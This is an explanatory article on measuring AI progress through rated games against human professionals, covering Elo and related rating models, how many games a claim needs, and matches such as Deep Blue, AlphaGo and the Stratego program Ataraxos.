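# How rated games with professional players are used to measure AI progress

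## Why use games with professional players to measure AI?

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks and a scoring rule that researchers share so they can compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a benchmark was a mark used as the reference point for other heights. Competitive games are among the oldest AI benchmarks. Christopher Strachey wrote a draughts program in 1951, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Since August 2025, the data-science site Kaggle has run Game Arena, where language models play one another at chess and, more recently, at poker and other games.

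Most of the games that became famous as measures of AI have clear rules and many serious players, some of whom play for a living. They usually also have a rating system that turns each player's results into a number.

Measuring progress requires a scale, a human reference point and repeatability. A scale shows by how much one system beat another, and a human reference point gives that number meaning outside the laboratory. Repeatability matters because, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) explains, testers can attribute a difference in results to the systems themselves only if test conditions stay constant. For games between language models, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, who work on Game Arena, lists these conditions as the game definitions, the model versions, the prompts, the random seeds where available, the software that reads the models' answers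 and the scoring rules. The paper also calls for a ranking that can add new models without replaying every pairing. None of these requirements involves people, so the human reference point has to come from the game's own players.

### The argument

The case for rated games with professional players rests on five premises:

1. The rules decide who won, so nobody has to judge the quality of the play.
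2. A large community has explored the game for years, so people have already found much of what strong play requires.
3. Professionals, who train for years and compete for money or titles, mark the top of human skill.
4. A rating system orders everyone between the beginner and the professional.
5. The scale outlives any one contest, so later systems can go on it too.

If all five hold, a result shows where a system stands among people and how far it has moved since the last system.

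Plaat (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs whose preface dates from April 2020. He writes that games offer "a clear and undisputed way to measure progress" because the rules define win and loss and programs can play each other or people. He then gives rough landmarks on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale in chess: about 800 for a beginner, 1600 for a mid-level player and 2400 for a professional. The word "undisputed" fits the rules better than it fits the rest of the argument.

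*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts wins and losses with the main alternative for comparing chatbots, which is to let people or other models vote on the answers. Such judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering replies, whereas the rules of chess determine who has won. But language models sometimes propose illegal moves, and the laws of chess do not settle how many attempts a model should get, so some results depend on a rule the testers chose. Game Arena allows four attempts and then scores the game as a loss. In its poker games, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold, and play continues.

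Go best illustrates the premises about community and professionals. Plaat describes dedicated Go schools in China, Korea and Japan, and professionals who live well from prize money. Programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts expected top-level play to be at least a decade away. Then AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016. Both the long stall and the jump were visible because Go players already had names for the levels in between, which a game invented for the experiment would have lacked.

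Chess ratings can measure a program's progress long before it reaches the level of the best human player. *Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025) lists Magnus Carlsen at the top of the world ranking with 2837, some 2,000 points above Plaat's beginner. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. A pass mark or a single match against a champion would not show a program's progress between those levels.

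Of the five premises, the one about reuse is the most open to doubt. It holds only if a rating keeps its meaning as players join and leave the rating pool, and the rules of a game don't guarantee that.

### Fixed question sets and opponents who improve

The usual alternative to a game is a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored as a percentage. It is cheap, and every system faces the same questions, but it has a maximum score and its answers can leak.

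A test stops separating the best AI systems when their scores approach the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the best result anyone has observed. They compared the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, with saturation more common among older benchmarks.

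The count of "nearly half" depends on how the study treats test size. In an invented example, the best model scores 95% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 93%. The formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the study. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.4 percentage points, so the two-point gap is 0.6 of a standard error. The saturation index is exp(−0.6²), or 0.70, which is the bottom of the band that Akhtar and colleagues label high. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the same gap is about six standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the square root from their own analysis, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. It seems safe to say that many fixed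 tests wear out, but the figure of "nearly half" is less certain than it appears.

Leakage, or contamination, happens when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that the score partly reflects memory. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) cites documented cases in leading models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Agent Island* (2026), a benchmark built from games among several models, starts from earlier research which found that rewording the questions is not enough to prevent leakage. Test sets can be kept private to limit leakage, but Akhtar and colleagues found that this had little effect on saturation. Their evidence is thin, since only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The finding is still plausible, because a private test also has a maximum score.

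Playing live opponents helps with both problems. A program can't memorise an answer key, because the right move depends on what its opponent has just done. And if the opponents improve, the test gets harder without anyone writing new questions. This second advantage depends on the opponents rather than the game. If a program always plays the same fixed opponent, it will eventually win every time, and its results can't show further improvement, just as an exam can't once a model gets full marks. The same happens with a pool of human players once a program beats all of them, and then only games against other programs can measure further gains.

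Models can memorise at least the opening phase of these games, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that the games' depth rules out rote memorisation. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes how language models in Game Arena's original chess format kept falling back on a narrow set of memorised opening lines, especially the Sicilian Defence. Kaggle responded by adding a second format in which each game starts from one of the twenty most popular openings in a large database, so that a model has to play from positions it did not choose. Strong human players memorise openings too, and nobody considers their ratings less valid for it, because memory is part of the skill. But memory alone is not enough for a whole game against an opponent who departs from the known lines.

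Testing models against live opponents takes many matches, whereas each new model takes a question set only once. Ten models form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair has to play many times. Plomecka and colleagues schedule fewer further matches for a pair once it looks clear which model is stronger, which saved 61.9% of the planned matches in the eight two-player games of their suite.

### Who plays, and what they can see

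In a game of perfect information, every player knows everything relevant to the decision. In chess, for example, both players see every piece. In a game of hidden information, which textbooks call imperfect information, some of it is concealed from some players, such as the cards in an opponent's hand. Simultaneous moves also count as hidden, since neither player knows what the other is about to do. Luck alone does not make a game one of hidden information. Backgammon has dice but conceals nothing, and Plaat notes that writers sometimes class it as a perfect-information game for that reason.

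When players can see everything in a game, a loss is usually due to a worse move. But when cards are hidden, a player can make the best available decision and still lose the hand, so testers need more hands to tell who is better.

Chess has the best-documented player base. Friedel reported in June 2025 that the lists of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) held 1,643,067 players, 502,209 of them with a rating in standard chess, the slow form of the game. Not all of them still compete. chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players*, a third-party count of FIDE's data, showed 297,286 active players in June 2026. Migla's *Rating analytics*, an older count on FIDE's site, found 352,234 people with a standard rating, about half of whom had played a tournament in the previous twelve months.

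However, the number of rated players in a country doesn't reliably show how strong its best players are. China has only about 658 active FIDE-rated players, yet Friedel ranks it third in the world by the average rating of its ten best. He attributes the small number to xiangqi, the Chinese form of chess, which most people there play instead.

The figures for Go are rough estimates and fairly old. International Go Federation's *About the IGF* gives "well over 40 million" players as of June 2012, the overwhelming majority of them in East Asia. For the federation's later count, *2016 Go Population Survey* (2016), national associations answered from their own data or their best guess, and someone who had once spent an hour learning the game could count as knowing the rules. A FIDE rating requires results against rated opponents, so the chess and Go totals are not directly comparable.

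| Game | Player base | Rating or title system | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 502,209 people on FIDE's standard list (June 2025) | One worldwide rating list; titles up to grandmaster | Perfect |
| Go | Well over 40 million players (federation's estimate, June 2012) | Amateur and professional dan ranks from national associations | Perfect |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Mostly in Japan, with its own professionals | Amateur grades and separate professional dan ranks | Perfect |
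| StarCraft II (a video game of armies and economies) | Online players worldwide, with professional tournaments | Matchmaking rating and leagues on the publisher's ladder | Hidden |
| Poker | Large, with many professionals and no central register | No common rating; players compare winnings | Hidden |
| Stratego (a board game with concealed pieces) | Small tournament scene, hardly any professionals | Tournament ratings and separate online ratings | Hidden |

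Only the chess and Go rows rest on a federation's count; the others describe the player base without measuring it.

### Games that fit badly

Chess comes closest to meeting all five premises. Go meets the first three about as well, but its titles are a poor substitute for ratings. Statista's *Number of professional Go players in Japan as of March 2024* reports that promotion in Japan depends partly on seniority and that players never lose a rank, so they accumulate at the top grades. A 9-dan title therefore reflects a past achievement, possibly from long ago. AlphaGo deserved the 9-dan rank it received from the Chinese Weiqi Association, but the rank is a very coarse measure of its strength because no higher one exists. The meaning of chess titles drifts as well. Friedel counted 524 grandmasters in 1993 and reports between 1,730 and 1,800 in 2025. Ratings calculated from games are a better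 way to compare a program with Go professionals.

Obscure games are poor tests because they lack a large community of serious players. Plomecka and colleagues asked fifteen AI researchers, all games specialists or enthusiasts, to rate the skills that ten games demand, and let them skip any game they did not know. Half the games drew no more than eight or nine raters, and at least one drew only three. The ten include Lines of Action and Dark Hex, a version of the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's stones. Even if a program beat every living expert at such a game, we would learn little about the limits of human skill, because so few people have tried to find them. Stratego has the same problem to a lesser degree.

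Other benchmarks have no human players. Agent Island, for example, deals with saturation and leakage by pitting models against each other and ranking them by the results. Game Arena's chess table, in its basic form, also lacks a human reference point. It sets the weakest model at zero and rates the others by how many points they are above it, so a score of 1325 there is not the same as a human chess rating of 1325. To estimate how the models compare with human players, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have to add a separate, approximate calibration against chess engines of known strength.

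A game can also be too small to keep measuring progress. Checkers (draughts on the 8 × 8 board) had serious champions and a long literature, but researchers have proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Two programs that never err would draw every game, so no rating system could separate them, and checkers would have the same ceiling that games were supposed to remove.

Luck makes skill harder to measure in poker than in chess. Game Arena plays 40 chess games for each pair of models, but 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Those hands come from 10,000 deals, each played twice with the seats and cards swapped so that both models face the same run of cards. An earlier contest among nine language models used only about 3,800 hands per model, compared with 180,000 in Game Arena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that the swap reduces luck without removing it. Replaying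 deals also makes the test less like ordinary poker, as does revealing both players' cards after every hand, which Game Arena does so that the models can learn each other's habits faster. Results are given in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per 100 hands, a unit that poker players know well. But this measures winnings against particular opponents. A player who wins ten big blinds per 100 hands from weak opponents may lose to a professional, and poker has no common rating to correct for the difference.

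## How does a rating system turn results into a scale?

Unlike a tally of poker winnings, a rating system adjusts each result for the opponent's strength. The best-known system is named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. According to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*, the US Chess Federation introduced his system in 1960 and FIDE adopted it in 1970.

### Expected scores and updates

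Elo's central idea is that the difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will take over many games. In the usual form today, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so in a game without draws E is simply the probability of winning. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A player with a lead of 400 points expects 10/11, or about 0.91, which is where the odds of ten to one come from.

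After a game, the system moves each player's rating towards the result:

R' = R + K(S − E)

Here S is the actual score and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800. The exponent is 200/400 = 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so E = 1/4.16, or about 0.24. With K = 20, the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and moves to 1615. The loser drops to 1785 if the same K applies. If the 1600 player had lost, their rating would have dropped by about 5 points. Gaining 15 points in 24% of games and losing 5 in the rest balances out, so if both ratings are right, neither player gains on average. If 1600 is too low, the player wins more often than expected, and the rating rises until it matches their results.

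A player's expected score in a tournament is the sum of their expected scores in the individual games. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) gives the example of Lajos Portisch, a Hungarian grandmaster who entered the 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee with a rating of 2635. His expected score against his fifteen opponents was 9.66. He scored 10.5, so with K = 10 he gained 8.4 rating points.

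A larger K lets ratings respond faster to real changes in strength but also makes them noisier. If a player's strength never changes, and they never draw and always meet equally strong, correctly rated opponents, luck alone makes their rating vary around its true value with a standard deviation of about 42 points at K = 20. K = 10 cuts this to about 30, but the rating then needs about 48 games, rather than 24, to close half the gap after a modest real improvement. FIDE therefore uses different values for different players. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a player who has ever reached 2400 gets a quarter of the K that applies to juniors and newcomers.

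Most of Elo's book uses a slightly different curve from the formula above. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the player who performs better wins. The difference between two such performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points, which determines the higher-rated player's chance of winning for a given rating gap. For a lead of 200 points, this curve and the newer logistic curve both give 76%, but they differ when the gap is large. At 600 points, the normal curve gives odds of about 58 to 1 and the logistic curve about 31 to 1.

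In the 1986 edition, Elo reported that both federations had programmed their computers with the logistic formula, which he thought might describe large gaps better. He couldn't settle the matter with data because, for a 100-game match between players 400 points apart, the two curves' predictions differ by only 1.2 points, while luck gives the score a standard deviation of 2.7. So a reported gap of 600 or 800 points between two programs depends partly on the choice of curve.

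The predictions are fairly accurate for ordinary tournament play. Elo compared actual with expected scores for 1,514 entrants in three twelve-round US Open tournaments. The differences had a standard deviation of 1.65 points, and chance alone should produce slightly less than 1.73. This is weak evidence about very large rating gaps, though, and the predictions have a known bias even at moderate ones. Regan notes that players with a 200-point lead actually score a little under 75%, and attributes this to uncertainty in the ratings. That makes sense, since a player at the top of a list is often there partly through luck, which makes the true gap smaller than the published one.

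### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing it first, for chess, in 1929. Each player has a single positive strength, π, and the probability that A beats B is

P = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery. Each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength, and one random draw decides the winner.

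Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by π_A gives P = 1 / (1 + π_B/π_A). If we define a player's rating as R = 400 × log₁₀ π, the ratio π_B/π_A becomes 10^((R_B − R_A)/400), and P is exactly Elo's expected score. An Elo rating is therefore a Bradley–Terry strength on a logarithmic scale, where every additional 400 points multiplies the strength by ten.

The model makes a strong assumption about players who have never met. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C. In ratings, A is 191 points above B and B is 191 above C, so A is 382 above C. Real players can break this rule, most obviously when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of such comparisons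 by its own measure of simplicity. This is a good reason to try it first, but its fit to a particular game must be tested against data.

Elo updates ratings after each game or tournament, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games, and older results gradually count for less. The alternative is to consider all the games together and find the ratings that make the full set of results most probable. With these ratings, each player's expected number of wins equals their actual number.

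The calculation is simple enough to do by hand for a few players:

1. Give everyone the same strength.
2. For each player, go through the opponents and divide the number of games against each by the sum of the two current strengths.
3. Add up these quotients, and divide the player's total wins by the sum. This is the player's new strength.
4. Rescale all the strengths so that they add up to 1, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

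Bradley applies this to a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. Version 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons. Every version starts with a strength of 0.25. Version 2 rises to 0.409 after one round and settles at 0.519, while versions 1, 3 and 4 settle at 0.108, 0.229 and 0.143. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but the model can still place version 3 about 82 Elo points above version 4 because both were compared with versions 1 and 2. The fit is good where it can be checked. For example, version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the model predicts 116.

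Fitting all the results at once suits a program that doesn't change between games, because a game from last month is then as informative as one from today. People's strength does change over time, and when Elo fitted 342 games played by Paul Morphy and his contemporaries from 1846 to 1862, he conceded that the period was too long for the ratings to have a clear meaning. A chess federation has to follow players through whole careers, so it is better served by updates that gradually give old results less weight.

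### Ratings that come with an uncertainty

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it rests on ten games or a thousand. The statistician Mark Glickman designed Glicko to fix this by storing a second number for each player, the rating deviation, which is the standard deviation of the estimate. A new player starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350. The deviation shrinks as the player plays and grows again during long breaks.

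In Glicko, a player's deviation largely replaces K in determining how far a result moves their rating. Suppose, as before, that a 1600 player beats an 1800 player, and that the opponent's deviation is 50. Glicko in effect treats the game as a measurement with a standard deviation of about 410 points and combines it with the winner's existing rating, weighting each by its precision. If the winner's deviation was 200, the rating rises by about 139 points. If it was 50, the rating rises by about 11. Results count for less against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. A later version, Glicko-2, also tracks how erratic a player's results are.

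Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel developed TrueSkill at Microsoft to match players on Xbox Live. It keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player's skill, and can handle teams and games with more than two sides. It treats a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills and converts the final placings into a series of comparisons. OpenSkill is an open-source library that does a similar job with faster approximate formulas from work by Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin.

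Both usually start a newcomer at a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 25/3. Leaderboards often show the mean minus three standard deviations, a cautious figure that is zero for a newcomer. If the model is right, a player's true skill falls below this figure only about once in 740 cases.

The cautious figure helps stop a lucky newcomer from topping the table, but it isn't the best estimate of strength. Suppose program A has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, while program B has a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1. The leaderboard ranks B well ahead, with 24 to A's 15, but A has about a 72% chance of being the stronger program if the two estimates are independent. Anyone comparing AI systems on such a table needs both the mean and the standard deviation, since a system can climb just by playing more games.

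### No zero, no meaning outside the pool

Elo set 2000 as the level of a strong amateur because chess players were already used to that number, and wrote that other numbers would have worked as well. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. So a player rated 2800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1400, and a percentage increase in a rating has no meaning. The odds grow quickly as the difference increases. The formula gives odds of nearly 18,000 to 1 in favor of a title contender at 2700 over a novice at 1000.

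A rating difference between two players is also meaningful only if a chain of games links them. Bradley requires the comparisons to be connected, meaning that nobody can split the players into two groups that have never played each other. If two such groups existed, someone could add 500 points to every rating in one of them without contradicting any result. This is why 1600 on one website and 1600 on a national list can represent different strengths. Even within one pool, the strength a rating represents can change over the years.

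A few games between the groups may not be enough if one group wins them all. Bradley notes that if versions 2 and 3 in the taste test had won every comparison against versions 1 and 4, the estimated strengths of versions 1 and 4 would shrink to zero. Those two could still be compared with each other, but the gap between the two pairs would have no finite estimate. Elo's performance formula has the same problem when a player scores 100%, and Regan mentions that rating systems use special patches for such cases.

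Near-perfect scores are almost as unhelpful. A program that wins 99% of its games against an opponent is about 800 points stronger, and one that wins 99.9% is about 1,200 points stronger, though the two programs differ by only nine losses in a thousand games. A 100–0 result shows with 95% confidence only that the winner is at least about 570 points stronger, and a 1,000–0 result raises that minimum to about 970. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a game without draws, Bradley–Terry strength can keep rising without limit while the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. To measure the rise, testers need opponents of intermediate strength who sometimes win.

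### Draws and the first move

Elo counted a draw as half a win and half a loss, as chess tournaments do. Ratings therefore predict how many points a player will score on average. The chess website Lichess explains that they do not predict how often games will be drawn. A player expected to average 0.5 points per game might draw every game, or win half and lose half.

The way draws are counted can change a rating difference substantially. In their 1974 match in Moscow, Anatoly Karpov beat Viktor Korchnoi with three wins, two losses and 19 draws. Counting each draw as half a point gives Karpov 52%, a lead of about 14 rating points. Leaving draws out gives him three wins from five games, or 60%, a lead of about 70 points. The draws are good evidence that the two men were close in strength, and leaving them out discards that evidence. Elo nevertheless mentions theorists who preferred to ignore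 draws because they thought this separated players better.

Other models predict draws explicitly. Bradley describes one from 1970 by the statistician Roger Davidson, in which the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a draw are proportional to π_A, π_B and ν√(π_A π_B). A higher ν makes draws more common, and draws become rarer as the gap in strength grows. With ν = 2, equal players draw half their games. If A is ten times as strong as B, A wins 58%, draws 37% and loses 6%, for an expected score of 76%. In plain Elo, that score corresponds to a lead of 200 points, but a strength ratio of ten normally corresponds to 400. So ratings from a model with a separate draw term can't be compared directly with ordinary Elo ratings.

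Elo's formulas contain no term for who moves first. Tournaments mostly handle this by having players alternate colours. A model can instead add a fixed bonus to the rating of whoever moves first, which is equivalent to multiplying that player's strength by a fixed factor, and estimate the bonus from the results. Bradley notes that balancing the order does not correct for the advantage exactly. In an invented game where moving first is worth 100 points, a player with a true lead of 400 has an expected score of 95% when moving first and 85% when moving second. The average corresponds to a lead of about 378. Unequal numbers of first moves can cause a larger error. A player who always moved first in this game would appear 100 points too strong.

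### How many games does a claim need?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, a score of 80%. Odds of 4 to 1 convert to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 241 points. That is the best single estimate from the match, but with only five games, the true lead could be much smaller or larger.

A standard way to find that range is to exclude win probabilities that would make such an extreme result unlikely. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game had been 28.4%, it would still have won at least four of the five games 2.5% of the time. If its chance had been 99.5%, it would have lost at least one game 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for its win probability is therefore about 28.4% to 99.5%, which corresponds to a rating difference of roughly −160 to +920 points. The match alone doesn't rule out that Lee was the stronger player, since a player has about a 19% chance of winning at least four of five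 games against an equal opponent. Even a 5–0 sweep would not quite have excluded equality by this test, because its chance would be 1 in 32, or about 3.1%, which is above the 2.5% cutoff.

The calculation also assumes that the games are independent and that the chances stay the same throughout. Both assumptions are doubtful when a human player is learning about an unfamiliar opponent and getting tired. However, the program's games outside the match can narrow the range.

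For longer matches, the 95% interval extends approximately 340/√(n × p × (1 − p)) points either side of the estimate, where n is the number of games and p is the expected score. The table shows how many games it takes to reduce this margin to 50 points, assuming no draws.

| True rating lead | Expected score | Games needed for ±50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 190 |
| 200 | 76% | about 250 |
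| 400 | 91% | about 560 |
| 600 | 97% | about 1,560 |
| 800 | 99% | about 4,730 |

Games between evenly matched opponents are by far the most informative, which is one reason to schedule matches adaptively instead of playing every pairing equally often. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many games. Game Arena runs 40 chess games between each pair of language models. For two equal models that never drew, 40 games would leave an uncertainty of about 108 points either way in their rating difference. Game Arena's ratings can be more precise because each model plays many opponents.

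Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make scores vary less. If half the games between two equal players are draws, about 93 games are enough for a margin of ±50 points.

Elo's own reliability table gives somewhat smaller errors. For 100 games, it lists a standard deviation of 5 points in the score and 28.3 points in the rating. But a score 5 points above even is 55%, which corresponds to 33 to 39 rating points in Elo's own conversion table. The 28.3 figure is lower because it treats each performance as directly measurable, when the rater sees only who won. It would be about right if a third of the games were draws. Elo sensibly advised waiting for at least thirty games before trusting a rating, but by "trusting" he meant being 95% sure of it to within 100 points. Using wins and losses alone, thirty games between equal players give a 95% margin of about 124 points either way.

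## How is an AI system placed on a human scale?

A rating has meaning only within its pool of players, so a program can get a human rating only by playing people or opponents that have played people. Researchers have usually challenged a champion to a match, entered the program on a public ladder (an online ranking whose matchmaker pairs players of similar rating), or tested it against opponents with known ratings.

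A champion match can show that a program beats one very strong person. A ladder run can show that it ranks above everyone who was playing there at the time. Games against opponents of known strength can place a program anywhere on the scale with little effort, but the result is only as accurate as the opponents' ratings.

### A match against a champion

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, in six games under tournament conditions with a prize fund of $500,000. Kasparov lost the first game. According to the University of Alberta's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, he then studied the program's play, found weaknesses in it, and won three of the remaining games and drew two, taking the match 4–2. A strength of the match format is that the human can learn between games, because a good opponent will look for weaknesses that ordinary test games might miss.

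Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. That is 58% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, but six games can't establish such a small lead. If equal players draw half their games, luck gives a six-game score a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 points, and Deep Blue finished only half a point above an even score. The result was a milestone because a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

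The conditions in 1997 were also contentious. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credit its success partly to a purpose-built chess chip and a database of grandmaster games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected from Kasparov, although none of that preparation came up in the match. Kasparov argued that IBM should have given him the program's earlier games. He had seen it play in 1996, but IBM had changed it since then.

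EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* adds that Kasparov accused IBM of creating a hostile environment and hinted that a person had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. Chess fans criticised him for playing below his usual level. If they were right, his published rating overstates the strength of the opponent Deep Blue beat.

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in a five-game match in March 2016. Each player had two hours of thinking time, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won 4–1, but those five games alone are consistent with AlphaGo being anywhere from about 160 rating points weaker than Lee to about 920 points stronger. AlphaGo had learned from professional games and from playing itself, while Lee could study only a handful of published games by an earlier version. Lee won the fourth game, but the match ended after the fifth, so it is unknown whether he could have won again.

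A recent Stratego match fixed several of these problems. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players reveal a piece's identity only when it fights. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. *Nature* published the work in October 2026.

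The match consisted of twenty games in July 2025, spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The Ataraxos archive has recordings of all the games, so other players can judge the quality of play.

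Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 300 points. If the two sides were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 matches. A rough 95% interval for the lead is 170 to 600 points.

These calculations treat the games as independent, but Sokota and colleagues stress that they were far from independent because Niemeijer kept changing his play. This could have skewed the result either way. Adapting should have helped him, but he may also have lost games by trying bad ideas as he searched for weaknesses. Still, a lead this large over twenty games is much better evidence than Deep Blue's narrow win or AlphaGo's five games.

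Games against a single opponent don't show how a program would do against other styles of play. Sokota and colleagues partly addressed this by letting people at the 2025 Stratego World Championship play Ataraxos, which won 38 of 40 games. The players varied in strength and chose to take part, so the 95% score doesn't show how far ahead of the contenders the program is. For Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the team arranged four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players, and its program won all four series.

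Teams also usually wait to issue a challenge until they expect to win. Champion matches are therefore a poor way to follow gradual progress, since they provide little information about a program in the years before it is ready.

### A long run on a public ladder

DeepMind (2022) reported that its Stratego program, DeepNash, had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. The Decoder gives its record against people as 42 wins in 50 games, or 84%. This ladder result is easy to confuse with the champion match three years later, in which Ataraxos scored almost the same percentage against the best player in the game's history.

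DeepNash's third place on a ladder after 50 games doesn't settle whether it could have beaten Niemeijer. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) includes a comment from De Boer, one of its co-authors, who expected DeepNash to do very well at a world championship. Sokota and colleagues, who were presenting a rival program, write that human players remained superior until Ataraxos.

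*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played on the public ladder for Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players command growing armies on a grid, see only the cells next to their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. Both move at the same time, once every half second. The same version of the program played under two account names from 8 April to 8 June 2026, and the matchmaker assigned its opponents.

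The program won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. That would correspond to a lead of 269 Elo points if all its opponents had been equally strong, but their strength varied widely. The following table groups the games against people by the opponent's rating on the site's own scale. The last column converts each win rate into a difference in Elo points.

| Opponent's site rating | Games | Program's win rate | Equivalent Elo lead |
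|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% | about 350 |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% | about 290 |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% | about 240 |
| 100 and above | 158 | 69.6% | about 145 |

So the overall win rate depends heavily on which opponents the matchmaker assigns. The last row is the most relevant to a comparison with top players.

The program also played the two highest-rated people. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, a rating lead of about 180 points with a 95% margin of about ±48. It beat shimatetsu 32–18, a lead of about 100 points with a margin of about ±100.

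The second result is weaker than it looks. At the end of the two-month window, the score against shimatetsu was 25–17, and an equal player would do at least that well 14% of the time. Straka and colleagues then extended the count to 20 September. The program won seven of the eight added games, which lowered the probability to 3.2%. They extended the record against Mithraaaa in the same way, but the later games barely changed that result. Fixing the number of games against both players in advance would have been better.

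The program finished first in all ten of the site's weekly tables during its run. The ten results are not independent, because players carry their ratings over from one week to the next. The tables also favour active players, because the site displays OpenSkill's conservative rating estimate, which tends to rise as someone plays more games.

To check the program's lead, Straka and colleagues collected all 173,776 ranked games that 14,616 players played on the ladder in those two months. They gave everyone a starting rating of 1500 and recalculated the ratings in order, with K (the number that sets how far one game can move a rating) at 10, 20 and 40. The program came first each time, by 137 to 156 points.

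They then estimated how much of this lead could be luck. They drew days at random from the two months, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratings from the games played on those days. They repeated this 20,000 times and counted how often another player was rated at least as high as the program. The table shows the results for all players and for the 571 who had played at least 100 games.

| K | Program's lead | Chance that another player is rated as high | Same, among players with 100 or more games |
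|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The lead looks almost certain or only likely depending on the choice of K. With K at 40, a rating reflects roughly a player's last ten games. Among more than 14,000 players, someone will probably be on a lucky run, so a 25% chance that another player is rated as highly doesn't mean a 25% chance that another player is as strong.

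K = 10 has the opposite problem. A strong player who starts at 1500 and gains less than ten points per win needs many games to reach their true level. The program had 1,147 games to do so, while the next most active of the ten highest-rated players had 403. Straka and colleagues defend K = 10 as the value FIDE uses for players who have reached 2400, but those players have normally built up their ratings over years rather than two months. The 3% figure, which uses the middle setting and counts only active players, seems a fairer summary. OpenSkill ratings give 0.7% to 2.3% for the same group.

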